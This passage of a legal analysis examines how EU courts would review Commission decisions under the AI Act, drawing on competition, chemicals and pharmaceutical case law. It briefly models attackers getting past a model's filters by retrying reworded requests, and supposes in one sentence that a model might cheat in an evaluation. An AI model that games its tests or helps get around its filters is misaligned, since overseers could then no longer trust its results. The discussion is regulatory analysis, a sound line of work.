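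In *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion on economic matters, but held that judges must still review how it interprets economic information. They must check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the conclusion.

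An accurate test result could still be incomplete or too weak to support the Commission's conclusion. For example, the AI Office might correctly report that a model solved 19 of 100 hacking tasks but ignore the safeguards on the version that customers use. Or the tasks might involve ordinary websites, while the Commission uses the result to predict attacks on power grids.

The Court considered this review especially necessary for predictions. Tetra Laval and Sidel mostly sold different products, so the harm depended on a chain of events that the Court called "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish". The quality of the evidence matters more when such a chain is longer and less certain.

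A claim that an AI model makes a pandemic more likely depends on a chain at least as long. Somebody has to want to cause one, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials, turn the model's advice into laboratory work and release the result. Even if the Commission could show that each of these five links was 80% likely to hold, and the links were independent, the whole chain would have only about a 33% chance of holding. That might still be an intolerable risk, but the Commission would have to present it as a one-in-three chance, not as the expected outcome.

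The Commission may describe an unprecedented attack, but it needs good evidence for the steps it can test. This does not require it to prove harm to a higher standard, which *CK Telecoms* ruled out. It also fits reasonably well with *Crédit Lyonnais*, where the Court let a supervisor rely on a scenario that had never occurred.

*Tetra Laval* also limits how complete the evidence must be. The Commission had to consider whether the law might deter the merged company from illegal tactics. It did not have to estimate how likely the authorities in each country were to detect those tactics, or what penalties would follow, because that would have been too speculative. By the same reasoning, an AI provider probably could not overturn a decision by arguing that the Commission should have estimated how many attackers the police would catch.

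The Commission lost the appeal anyway. Agence Europe reported that the Commission had refused to take account of Tetra Laval's commitments about its future conduct, and the Court of Justice held that it could not automatically rule out such commitments. An AI provider might similarly promise to keep certain filters in place or to check the identity of users who want help with virology. The Commission could find the promise inadequate, but would be unwise to ignore it.

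### The rats and the density of the dust

The EU courts applied this kind of review to laboratory science in the litigation over titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee concluded by consensus in September 2017 that it should be classified only as a suspected carcinogen. The Commission followed that opinion in a regulation of October 2019, which covered powders in which at least 1% of the particles were no more than 10 micrometres across.

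In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued the Commission in the General Court. Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Chemicals Agency supported the Commission.

The classification depended heavily on one experiment, the Heinrich study of 1995, in which rats breathed very fine titanium dioxide particles and developed malignant lung tumours. Lungs normally clear out dust, but if an animal inhales more than its lungs can clear, the resulting inflammation can lead to cancer. The companies argued that the rats' lungs had been so overloaded that the study did not reliably show whether titanium dioxide causes cancer.

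The committee therefore had to estimate how full the lungs were. It used the Morrow calculation, which depends on the volume of the particles. Volume is mass divided by density, and the committee used the standard density of single, solid particles. But very fine particles tend to clump together, and the gaps inside a clump make it less dense than solid material, so the same mass takes up more room.

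Solid titanium dioxide has a density of roughly 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, so 4 milligrams take up about 1 cubic millimetre. If the clumps had a density of only 2 (an illustrative figure), the same dust would take up 2 cubic millimetres. Someone who used the solid value would think the lungs were half as full as they were, and might accept a study they should have rejected.

In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the committee's finding that the overload was acceptable was implausible because it had not taken into account the characteristics of the tested particles, their tendency to clump or the lower density of the clumps. The Commission made the same manifest error by relying on the committee's opinion.

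The General Court added a second reason. EU law allows this classification only for a substance with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The court read this to mean a property the substance has in itself, whereas the danger here arose only with certain particles, in a certain form, size and quantity.

The Commission and France appealed. In February 2025, Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to set the annulment aside and send the case back. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, an article for the law firm Fieldfisher, quotes her view that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta thought the General Court had recognised that the committee considered the clumping, and had only disagreed with the committee's choice of density. She partly sympathised with the complaint that the committee had not explained that choice clearly, but did not think a poor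 explanation proved that it had overlooked something. In her view, a court could still annul a classification if the Commission's choice was "scientifically impossible".

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice held that the General Court had exceeded its powers by deciding for itself whether the density was appropriate, since that required a scientific assessment. But it upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the study (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide*, 2025). It did not examine the dispute about intrinsic properties.

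| | Had the committee taken the clumping into account? | Could a court reject the density it used? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Court | No | Yes, in effect | Annulment |
| Advocate General Ćapeta | Yes, although it explained itself poorly | Only if the choice was scientifically impossible | Advised setting the annulment aside |
| Court of Justice | Its opinion did not show that it had | No, that was a scientific question | Annulment upheld |

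### Finding an omission or redoing the science

On one reading, the Court of Justice only checked for an omission. It did not decide which density was right or whether titanium dioxide causes cancer. The law firm Altius, writing for Chambers, calls this "negative" review, in which a court may identify an error in a technical assessment. The court may not go on to determine the correct result, which would be "positive" review. The committee could in principle have used the same density again if it had explained why the clumping did not change its conclusion.

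On the other reading, a court cannot find a relevant omission without making some scientific judgments. The committee's opinion must have left out many details about the rats, such as their bedding, that were no reason to annul the classification. To single out the clumping as relevant, the judges had to accept that clumps take up more room and that the load on the lungs affects how reliable the study is. Chambers concedes that the distinction is subtle, because finding an error often involves the same considerations that determine the right answer. The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, goes further and calls the judgment contradictory.

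The two courts may also have disagreed less than the appeal judgment suggests. According to the 2022 press release, the General Court mainly criticised the committee for failing to take certain factors into account, and the Court of Justice held nearly the same thing three years later.

The first reading is still the better description of what the Court of Justice did. The Court needed only a little science, and the main point was hardly in dispute, since the committee itself knew that the particles clump. The Court left to the experts the harder question of how much difference the clumping made. Its approach also leaves the authority more freedom. If the General Court's reasoning had stood, the committee could hardly have used the standard density again. It can now defend that density in a new opinion, although a new classification might still fail on the unresolved point about intrinsic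 properties.

The disagreement between Ćapeta and the Court of Justice matters more for AI than the argument about density. They differed on who should lose when an authority makes an important technical choice without explaining it. Ćapeta would not have inferred from the committee's silence that it had ignored the clumping. In the passages Kila quotes, the Court required the authorities to be able to show that they had "actually exercised their discretion" by considering everything relevant. It found nothing in the committee's opinion to show this and did not accept scientific uncertainty as an excuse.

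The AI Office's engineers might spend a week discussing whether their test conditions were realistic. If the evaluation report gave only the final score, a court that followed the Court of Justice would probably treat the question as one the engineers had never considered.

### What the AI Office could leave out

The closest equivalent to the density problem in an AI evaluation would be a standard setting that the AI Office used without considering whether it suited the case. Elicitation involves many such settings. In the invented cyber example, better tools and more time raised the model's score from 12 tasks to 19. If the evaluators used the same setup for every model, the provider could challenge them to show that they had considered whether likely attackers could reproduce it. If they had explained in their report that a competent criminal group could build the same tools in a month,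 the court would probably not overturn that judgment, even if the provider's experts thought it would take a year.

Ignoring a model's safeguards would be an even more obvious omission. The AI Office may well test the model with its filters off, but before restricting the version on the market, it also has to consider what happens with them on.

Suppose that without filters a model gives useful answers to 80% of dangerous requests, and that the filters on the public version block 95% of those answers. Only 4% of requests then succeed. An AI Office decision that relied on the 80% alone would be very vulnerable in court. But an attacker who tries 20 wordings of a request has about a 56% chance of getting at least one useful answer, if each attempt is independent. A decision based on that calculation would be much safer, although the provider could argue that its filters learn from repeated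 attempts or that it would ban the account first.

If the provider has published the model's weights, the filters matter much less, because users can remove them. The AI Office would still be wise to write this down, though a sentence or two might be enough where the point is obvious.

The AI Office might also overlook a test that contradicts its conclusion. If a national AI security institute had examined the same model and found that it could do little to help attackers, the Commission would have to address that result, though it would not have to accept it. In the titanium dioxide case, the Court of Justice confirmed that experts who consider all the evidence may give some studies more weight than others. The Commission could explain, for example, that it gave the institute's result less weight because the institute had tested an earlier version or allowed the model only one attempt at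 each task.

Outside evaluators would not protect the Commission, because it would adopt their mistakes along with their conclusions, as it did with the chemicals committee. The Commission would need staff who could spot omissions in an outside report before relying on it.

According to Chambers, the EU courts ask whether the authority ignored something that could have changed the overall assessment and made the decision implausible, so not every omission would invalidate a decision. The density mattered because it supported the overload calculation, the calculation supported the Heinrich study, and the study was decisive for the classification. A gap in one of several independent evaluations would matter much less, as *CK Telecoms* suggests.

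This gives the Commission a reason not to rely on a single test, even a very good one, and gives providers a reason to raise possible omissions early, in their reply to the preliminary findings. If a provider has written three pages on how its filters handle repeated requests and the decision does not mention that material, the court will easily see what the Commission left out.

### The price of close review

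EU courts have examined the science behind regulation more closely over the past two decades, mostly in cases that industry brought. Lawyers who advise industry tend to welcome this. Kila argues that the titanium dioxide judgment prevents authorities from using scientific uncertainty as a blanket justification, and that Ćapeta's approach would have reduced judicial review to a superficial check of procedure. The second claim is a little unfair to Ćapeta, who would still have let courts check whether the experts had objectively examined the factors they needed to consider. But her threshold of scientific impossibility would be extremely hard for an AI provider to meet, because almost no prediction about a new model is scientifically impossible.

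Others worry about the effect on public protection. foodwatch expects the judgment to encourage more industry challenges to the classification of hazardous substances. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, still supports the classification as a precaution. It says scientists disagree about whether the tumours seen in rats could also occur in people, and that nobody can completely rule them out after high exposure. Close review therefore removed a warning that a public health body still considers justified, although nobody had shown that the substance was safe.

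The same could happen with an AI model that really is dangerous. An evaluation involves hundreds of choices about prompts, tools, time limits and scoring, and a provider with enough money can find one that the AI Office did not discuss. If every such omission led to an annulment, the Commission would lose most cases about the best-funded providers' models.

The requirement that the omission be important removes much of this danger. The remaining burden is mainly that of writing better reports, which seems modest compared with withdrawing a frontier model. RIVM disagrees with the outcome but also concludes that scientific opinions that influence regulation need more precise language. The burden would be greater in an emergency, when the evaluators might have only days to test a model and explain their methods. A court should then judge the report by what was possible in the time available,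 much as *Pfizer* required an assessment only as thorough as the circumstances allowed.

The stronger worry is that close review applies mainly to decisions that restrict a model, because outsiders can rarely challenge lenient ones. The Commission may therefore write careful reports when it restricts a model and thin ones when it leaves a model alone. Weaker review would not solve that problem, because it would not make lenient decisions easier to challenge.

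### No board of appeal for AI models

In *ACER v Aquind* (2023), the Court of Justice decided how closely an EU agency's specialist board of appeal must review technical questions.

In 2018, the EU's energy regulation agency, ACER, refused to exempt Aquind's planned electricity cable between Great Britain and France from some of the EU's rules on such projects. ACER's board of appeal upheld the refusal after checking the complex technical points only for manifest errors. The General Court annulled the board's decision, and the Court of Justice agreed that the board had to review those points in full. The board has expertise that judges lack. If it could check only for manifest errors, the General Court would be carrying out a limited review of a decision that itself rested on limited review.

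Without such a board, a provider that disagrees with the AI Office's engineers cannot appeal to other engineers with the power to overrule them. The General Court can commission its own expert report, but rarely does.

The case law gives little support to a provider who argues that the court should look more closely to make up for this. *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market* (Burelli, 2026) discusses two judgments of June 2025 about a temporary price cap that ACER had set on certain electricity trades. The energy companies RWE and Uniper could not take their complaints to the board of appeal, because the cap was a general rule and the board hears only challenges to individual decisions. The General Court held that direct access to the EU courts protected them well enough, even though judges can review technical matters only to a limited extent.

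The General Court thought that the legislature could give RWE and Uniper a less specialised form of review because their connection to ACER's act was more distant than that of a company to which the agency addresses a decision. That reasoning would not apply to the provider of a restricted AI model, because the Commission would be restricting the provider's own product. But companies that challenge the Commission's merger decisions are in the same position as the provider and have no board of appeal either, so a court is unlikely to find that the AI Act denies providers effective protection.

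The lack of such a board does have two advantages for AI providers. They could go straight to court, which would save time, and they would not face an extra condition on appeals. If a case has already been through one of these boards, a company that loses in the General Court can appeal to the Court of Justice only if the case raises an issue important for the unity, consistency or development of EU law.

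Burelli finds the present arrangement unsatisfactory and argues that access to specialist review could more sensibly depend on how technical an act is than on who challenges it. Decisions about frontier models would then be among the first to deserve a specialist board. The board would need perhaps a dozen people who understood AI evaluations, were independent of both the AI Office and the providers, and could decide while the model still mattered. Such people would be hard to find, as independent evaluators are.

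The reasoning in *Aquind* also supports a thorough technical review of the provider's finding by the AI Office, the only reviewer with engineers who could carry one out. If the AI Office checked only the provider's process and the court then checked only for manifest errors in the AI Office's work, nobody outside the company would have fully examined whether the model was safe. The comparison is loose, because the AI Office is a regulator and not an appeal body.

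### How often the Commission loses

Figures from competition law give a rough idea of how demanding the EU courts are in practice. In *Mapping Reversals*, a working paper published by the Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute, Schrepel and Parrish (2025) studied the record of Margrethe Vestager, competition commissioner from November 2014 to November 2024. They found that the Court of Justice of the European Union at least partly overturned 27.47% of the decisions first issued under her leadership that reached it.

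Schrepel and Parrish searched the EU courts' database for competition judgments and identified 241 cases on antitrust, mergers and state aid (government support for companies). They included cases about decisions from before Vestager's time if the Commission's lawyers pursued the cases under her leadership. They recorded the outcome of each case and, where the Commission lost at least in part, whether the court's reasons were mainly about procedure or about the legal analysis of the conduct.

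The Commission's results in court varied by field. It lost on 24.6% of the antitrust decisions that reached judgment. In state aid, it lost mostly on substance rather than procedure. Only seven merger cases reached the court, and the Commission lost two of them.

The Commission's loss rate in merger cases depends heavily on what one counts. Two losses out of seven is 29%, but Schrepel and Parrish put the two at 0.05% of all the merger decisions that Vestager issued. Most companies get the approval they want and have no reason to sue. Those that do sue probably think they have a decent chance, so the Commission's position is likely to be weaker in their cases than in the average decision.

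The study has other limits. Schrepel and Parrish say that the sample is too small for specific figures to be statistically significant. They seem to have counted judgments of the Court of Justice but not disputes that ended in the General Court, where an AI provider's case would begin and might well end. They count a partial loss as a reversal, even if most of the decision survived. They also list one judgment, on the Polish energy company Orlen, twice. The duplicate hardly changes the overall picture, but it is a reason not to rely on the two decimal places in 27.47%.

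The figures are an even rougher guide to AI cases. State aid disputes are often about whether a tax rule or a loan gave a company an unfair advantage, and they seldom involve anything like a laboratory test. When the Commission lost on substance, it may have been because it misinterpreted the law, which the courts decide for themselves. The competition department also has decades of experience and many earlier judgments to draw on. The AI Office has neither, so its first decisions could be more likely to be annulled, although it may compensate by choosing only its strongest cases.

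The AI Office will probably also make fewer decisions than the competition department, because it supervises a small group of wealthy companies and will formally act against few of them. The competition department approves most of the mergers it examines, whereas a company ordered to withdraw a leading model would have strong reason to sue. A much larger share of the AI Office's important decisions may therefore end up in court.

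## How the remedy changes the review

In the hacking example, the model solved 12 of 100 tasks in the provider's test and 19 in the AI Office's, and the provider's rules required much stronger safeguards at 20. The Commission could respond by requesting those safeguards, by keeping the model off the market while it investigates, or by fining the provider. Its chances in court would depend on which measure it chose, even with the same test results. Courts can uphold a measure that protects people from a future danger despite considerable doubt about that danger, but a fine punishes past conduct, so doubt helps the provider.

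### Proportionality and the choice of measure

Any measure under Article 93 must be proportionate, which the EU courts check in three steps. The measure must be suitable, meaning it can reduce the risk. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome measure would work as well. Its drawbacks must also not be out of proportion to what it achieves.

In the hacking example, the Commission could choose from a ladder of responses:

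| Response | Would it reduce the risk? | The provider's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Not by itself | We have already tested the model |
| Stronger safeguards, such as filters on hacking requests | Yes, if they withstand repeated attempts | They would also block people who defend networks |
| Restricted access, such as hacking help only for verified security firms | Yes, if the identity checks work | Better filters would be enough |
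| Withdrawal | Yes, unless users switch to a similar model | Restricting access would be enough |

The second step probably causes the most argument, because a company can nearly always name a milder measure. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the case about insecticides and bees, the producers proposed monitoring, compulsory labels and deflectors that keep the dust from sowing machines away from bees, according to the judgment on BAILII. The General Court rejected them all. Monitoring collects data about a risk but does not prevent it, and it is hard to check whether farmers follow a label. The European Food Safety Authority could not rule out significant exposure even with deflectors, which also did not reduce exposure to insecticide in nectar and pollen.

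The same answer would apply to an AI provider that offered more testing instead of safeguards, or to one that relied on terms of use forbidding customers to hack anyone, because those terms work much like a label.

The producers also attacked the ban on amateur use, calling it absurd to stop people using the products indoors when honeybees live outdoors. Bayer said a survey showed that some 80% of people read pesticide labels always or most of the time, but the figure was 66% in the copy it gave the court. The court thought some amateurs would be tempted to use indoor products outside, and that a complete ban gave more certainty than relying on their consciences. Professional growers could still use the insecticides in greenhouses. The Commission could use this reasoning to defend a rule that let verified security firms keep using a model's hacking abilities but barred the public from doing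 so.

The court applied a fairly lenient test in *Bayer*, asking only whether the restrictions were "manifestly inappropriate" or manifestly went beyond what was necessary. An AI provider could argue for a closer check because Article 93 allows measures only "where necessary and appropriate". If those words set a legal condition, judges might ask whether a milder measure would have worked, not just whether the Commission could reasonably doubt that it would. No court has ruled on this. Either way, judges would probably give the Commission some discretion in choosing between two kinds of filter, but examine the withdrawal of a model more closely.

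The third step needs a way to compare costs with benefits. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems using a test from safety engineering, under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Article 55 does not contain this test, but a court could borrow the idea. Identity checks would easily pass if they cost €5 million a year and prevented attacks with an expected cost of €50 million. Withdrawing the model would fail if it prevented another €2 million of expected damage but cost users €3 billion. The test is harder to apply to a rare catastrophe, because the estimate of the damage could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

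### The restrictions on fipronil

The Commission can lose at this stage even if the court does not find its measure too strict. On the day it ruled against Bayer, the General Court also decided *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018), about another insecticide, fipronil. In August 2013 the Commission had limited fipronil to greenhouse crops and the seeds of a few vegetables harvested before they flower. According to the court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the court annulled most of these restrictions because the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting. This breached the precautionary principle, which the Commission had relied on.

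The Commission did not have to do much to avoid this. Bayer had made the same complaint about the other insecticides and lost. Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, report that the court required the Commission only to inform itself of the likely effects, good and bad, and not to produce a formal written assessment or a precise calculation of costs. Several member states had already suspended some uses of the insecticides and had not reported any harm to farming or the environment. One of the producers objected that "if one does not look one will not find", but the court let the Commission treat the lack of reports as evidence that there was no harm.

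Bozzini and Stokes point out that the Commission's guidance has since become stricter. Its 2017 handbook on regulation calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes precaution. An AI provider could cite the handbook, but the *Bayer* judgment suggests that a few pages of well-informed analysis in the decision would probably satisfy a court.

For an AI model, those pages should cover what users would do without it. If many would switch to a freely downloadable model with weaker safeguards, withdrawal might increase the number of attacks. The Commission should also consider hospitals or power companies that have built the model into their systems and could not replace it quickly. A decision that discussed only the model's danger could be challenged on the ground that succeeded in *BASF Agro*, even if the danger was real.

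### Withdrawing a product that is already on the market

*Artegodan v Commission* (2002) concerned the most severe remedy, withdrawal from the market. In 1996 the Commission had let several slimming drugs stay on the market with revised product information. In 2000 it ordered the member states to withdraw them. By then doctors had come to think that a treatment for obesity should produce lasting weight loss, but the drugs' known risks and the data on how well they worked had not changed.

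The Court of First Instance annulled the decisions mainly because the Commission had no power to adopt them, but added that they would have failed anyway. According to the judgment on BAILII, an authority that wants to withdraw a medicine's authorisation while it is valid must prove that a condition for withdrawal is met. It needs "solid and convincing evidence" that may reasonably raise doubts about the medicine, but it does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. In principle the evidence must be new, and a new consensus among doctors is not enough if no new data support it. The General Court later confirmed, in a judgment excerpted on Lexploria, that an authorisation must stay in place if the Commission cannot establish any of the conditions for withdrawing it.

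The Commission appealed and lost. In its *Judgment of the Court* (2003), the European Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had lacked the power to order the withdrawals. The Court did not address the reasoning about evidence, so that reasoning carries somewhat less weight.

An AI provider could still rely on *Artegodan*. Suppose evaluators come to believe that the danger from hacking begins when a model solves 10 tasks instead of 20, but nobody has run a new experiment. Under the reasoning in that case, the change of expert opinion alone would be a weak ground for recalling a model that solves 12.

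But the drug companies in *Artegodan* were protected partly because they had already proved to a public authority that their products were safe and effective. The law could therefore presume for five years that this remained true. An AI provider has given no such proof before release. The Commission could reasonably argue that a model deserves a much weaker presumption than a medicine, and that a first independent test of it is new evidence in any case.

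### Interim measures before an investigation opens

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets it order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, before it has finished testing. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission also needs a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified at first sight. It can use this power only before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

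The power was already in the March 2026 draft, as PPC Land (2026) reported. In response, CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete it, arguing that EU law allows such measures against AI systems but not against the models inside them, and that they could be technically unworkable for open-source models. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Commission to keep the power after opening proceedings, and called the time limit "an arbitrary constraint". The Commission kept both the power and the time limit, so it loses the power when it opens proceedings, which is usually when its suspicions have become more serious.

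It is doubtful whether the AI Act gives the Commission this power. An implementing regulation can set out how to apply a law but cannot add to it. The regulation cites as its basis Article 92(6), which concerns evaluations, and Article 101(6), which lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that stops a company from selling its product is hard to describe as a procedural safeguard for that company. The regulation's recitals do not mention interim measures. By contrast, the Digital Services Act and the EU's main competition regulation both grant the power in the law itself.

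The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them, because otherwise its final decision might come too late to be useful. The AI Act also aims to prevent serious harm, and a power to recall models would be less effective if the Commission could not act quickly.

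Two other judgments help the provider. In *Ford v Commission* (1984), the Court of Justice annulled an interim measure because it went beyond what the final decision could have ordered. Proceedings under Article 101 can end only in a fine, which does not take a model off the market. In *Artegodan*, the Court of First Instance refused to find an implied power to issue binding decisions in a purely consultative procedure, because EU institutions may act only within the powers the Treaties and legislation give them.

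The Commission could answer that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim measure is only a temporary version of a power it has. That is its strongest argument, but it also suggests that the Commission should use Article 93 instead, which would avoid the dispute over the legal basis and give it a clearer way to enforce its decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93". The page doesn't mention ignoring an interim measure under the Implementing Regulation. The AI Act also refers to periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, but the Future of Life Institute noted that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission could impose them or how high they could go, and the final regulation doesn't either.

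CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives the provider no right to be heard. The hearing rules that apply under Article 94 partly address this. If a case is too urgent for a prior hearing, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. CCIA Europe's alternative, requiring evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, would have made the power much harder to use against a danger such as biological misuse, where nobody can say when an attack might happen.

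The deadline for a direct challenge to the Implementing Regulation passed in October 2026. But under Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provider that challenges an interim measure against it can still argue in that case that Article 5(3) is unlawful.

### Asking the court to suspend a measure

BASF won its case nearly five years after the Commission restricted fipronil. A provider that cannot wait that long can ask the president of the General Court to suspend a Commission measure under Article 278 of the Treaty, or to order another temporary arrangement under Article 279. In very urgent cases, the president can suspend the measure within days, before the Commission has replied.

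To have the measure suspended, the provider must meet three conditions. Its case must look arguable. It must need suspension urgently because it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Its interest in suspension must also outweigh the public interest in keeping the measure in force.

A provider could probably meet the first condition, at least against an interim measure whose legal basis is in doubt. The second is much harder to meet, because EU judges seldom treat financial loss as irreparable. They reason that the company can claim compensation later. They usually make an exception only if the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position. A small provider with one product might qualify for this exception. A company such as Google could hardly claim that losing one model in Europe would ruin it, but it might argue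 that customers who moved to a rival during a long ban would never come back.

The prospect of damages is a less convincing reason to refuse a suspension than it sounds, because the provider may later fail to get them. Salvatore (2017), in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market*, discusses Artegodan's claim for its losses after it won its case. The General Court held that an unlawful withdrawal does not by itself entitle a company to damages. The breach must also be sufficiently serious, which is difficult to show in a field with complex rules and uncertain science.

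The third condition favours the Commission whenever health is at stake. In 1996 the Court of Justice refused to suspend the ban on exporting British beef, holding that public health must take precedence over economic considerations. Pfizer also failed to have the ban on its antibiotic suspended while its case was pending. A provider would have a better chance if it asked for a narrower suspension. It could offer to keep its strongest filters on and serve only verified customers until the judgment, which would leave the public less exposed.

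### Fines and unlimited jurisdiction

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with almost no revenue.

The Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" broke the Act's rules for its models, mishandled a request for information, ignored a measure requested under Article 93 or refused access for an evaluation. In setting the amount, the Commission must take into account the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Those commitments will probably help a signatory that tried to follow the Code, but might count against one that signed and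 then ignored it.

According to *Recital 169*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the EU courts can review every Commission decision under the Act but have unlimited jurisdiction only over penalties. That jurisdiction lets them cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suppose the Commission recalls a model and fines its provider €300 million. If the judges think the fine should have been €30 million, they can set that amount themselves. They can also annul the recall if they think better filters would have been enough, but they cannot order the filters instead.

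The leading cases on this power are *KME Germany v Commission* and *Chalkor v Commission*, both from December 2011. The companies had taken part in a cartel in copper plumbing tubes. They argued that the General Court had deferred so much to the Commission that they never had the real hearing before a judge that EU fundamental rights guarantee.

The Court of Justice dismissed both appeals but set strict rules for judicial review. The EU courts may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts. They must apply the tests from *Tetra Laval* to the Commission's evidence, and they can replace the Commission's fine with the amount they consider right. The Court held that this review, together with the power to change the fine, gives companies effective protection. It found that the General Court had examined the evidence closely enough. The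 General Court had also cut Chalkor's fine by 10% because the Commission had overlooked that the company took part in only some of the cartel's arrangements.

Under *KME* and *Chalkor*, the company has to identify the errors in the decision and produce evidence of them, because the court does not investigate the case itself. A provider that only complains that the AI Office's test was unfair will get much less from the judges than one that points to the seven tasks on which the two sides' results differ.

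Unlimited jurisdiction also concerns only the amount of the fine, as the Court of Justice held in *Galp Energía España v Commission* (2016). The courts decide whether the provider broke the law under the ordinary review of legality. In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), which involved a fine of €497 million, the Court of First Instance said that it would in principle give the Commission's complex technical assessments only a limited review. *Microsoft* predates *KME*, and the Commission could not safely rely on it to defend a weak finding. But a provider should not assume that the judges will redo an AI evaluation just because there is a fine.

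The presumption of innocence may help the provider more. In fining cases, judges resolve any remaining doubt in the company's favour. The AI Office's result alone gave about a 44% chance that the model had reached the tier. That could justify a request for safeguards, but it would leave far too much doubt to support a fine that depended on the model having reached the tier.

The doubt must be supported by evidence, though. In *E.ON Energie v Commission* (2012), the Commission had fined an energy company €38 million because someone had broken an official seal during an inspection. The company argued that the seal might have been too old to work properly. The Court of Justice held that when the Commission's evidence is in principle sufficient, a company cannot defeat it merely by raising the possibility that something had made it unreliable. By the same logic, a provider could not avoid a fine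 by suggesting that the AI Office's model might have cheated in the test. It would need to show, for example from the records of the runs, that the model probably did.

### Whether a careful provider can be negligent

In EU competition law, a company acts intentionally or negligently if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive, even if it did not know it was breaking the law. The Court of Justice applied this standard strictly in *Schenker* (2013), holding that companies could be fined even though they had relied on a law firm's advice that their price agreement was legal. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court used a similar standard for fines under the EU's data protection law.

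If the courts carried this over to the AI Act, following its own Framework would not be enough to protect a provider, because the provider wrote the Framework and a company cannot set the standard for its own negligence. A genuine disagreement among experts is a better defence. The companies in *Schenker* knew they were fixing prices and were wrong only about the law, whereas a provider that chose a safety margin which competent outsiders also defended may have had no way of knowing that its safeguards fell short.

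| What the provider did | Was it negligent? |
|---|---|
| Used a margin of 5 that several independent evaluators also considered adequate | Probably not |
| Followed a Framework with a tier that no independent expert would defend | Probably |
| Left out an internal test in which the model solved 19 tasks | Almost certainly, and perhaps intentionally |
| Received the AI Office's score of 19 and kept its finding without answering it | Probably, from that point on |

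Many of these cases would depend on the provider's records. A company that recorded why it rejected a larger margin, and which of its staff disagreed, would give the Commission some useful evidence against it. But the company could also use those records to show that it had taken the question seriously, which would be very hard without them.

The Commission could avoid most of this argument by first requesting specific safeguards under Article 93. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it for the refusal. The provider could hardly claim to be unaware of what it had to do, because the request would have specified it. It would have to argue instead that the request was unlawful, and raise that defence in time.

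### Punishment under an open-ended duty

Under EU law, even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear legal basis, as the Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984), a case about payments for storing beef. A provider fined because its risk tier was 65% instead of 60% could fairly argue that neither Article 55 nor any guideline or judgment had set the limit.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because the courts accept broad wording if a company could reasonably have foreseen how they would apply it. They expect professionals to take particular care and get advice where necessary. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and kept records for cartels in industries where it did no business itself. The consultancy argued that it could not have known the ban on cartels applied to it. The Court answered that judges may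 clarify the law case by case, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable at the time.

Anyone who had read Article 55 could foresee a fine for never testing a model's hacking ability. A signatory to the Code could also foresee a fine for leaving out the safety margin, since the Code spells out that step. But a provider could not foresee a fine for choosing a margin of 5 when the Commission later decides on 10, unless the Commission had published its figure or told the provider before the release. Legal certainty therefore protects providers mainly in disputes where experts disagree, which are also where negligence is hardest to prove. It would not prevent the Commission from requesting a larger margin from then on.

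The fine can also reflect how new the rule is. When the Commission first penalised AC-Treuhand, in 2003, it fined the company only €1,000 because it had rarely pursued consultancies before. Six years later, the Commission fined the company €348,000 for its role in two other cartels, although that conduct had ended before the first decision. The first AI provider to breach Article 55 in an unexpected way could ask for a symbolic fine on the same grounds. If the Commission refused, the judges could use their unlimited jurisdiction to reduce the fine to a symbolic amount.

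## Evidence from the Commission's enforcement against online platforms

The Commission has fined two online marketplace companies for breaching an open-ended duty to manage systemic risk, though neither case concerned an AI model. The duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places extra obligations on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As under the AI Act, the company assesses its own risks and chooses its own safeguards, and the Commission reviews both.

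### How the wording compares

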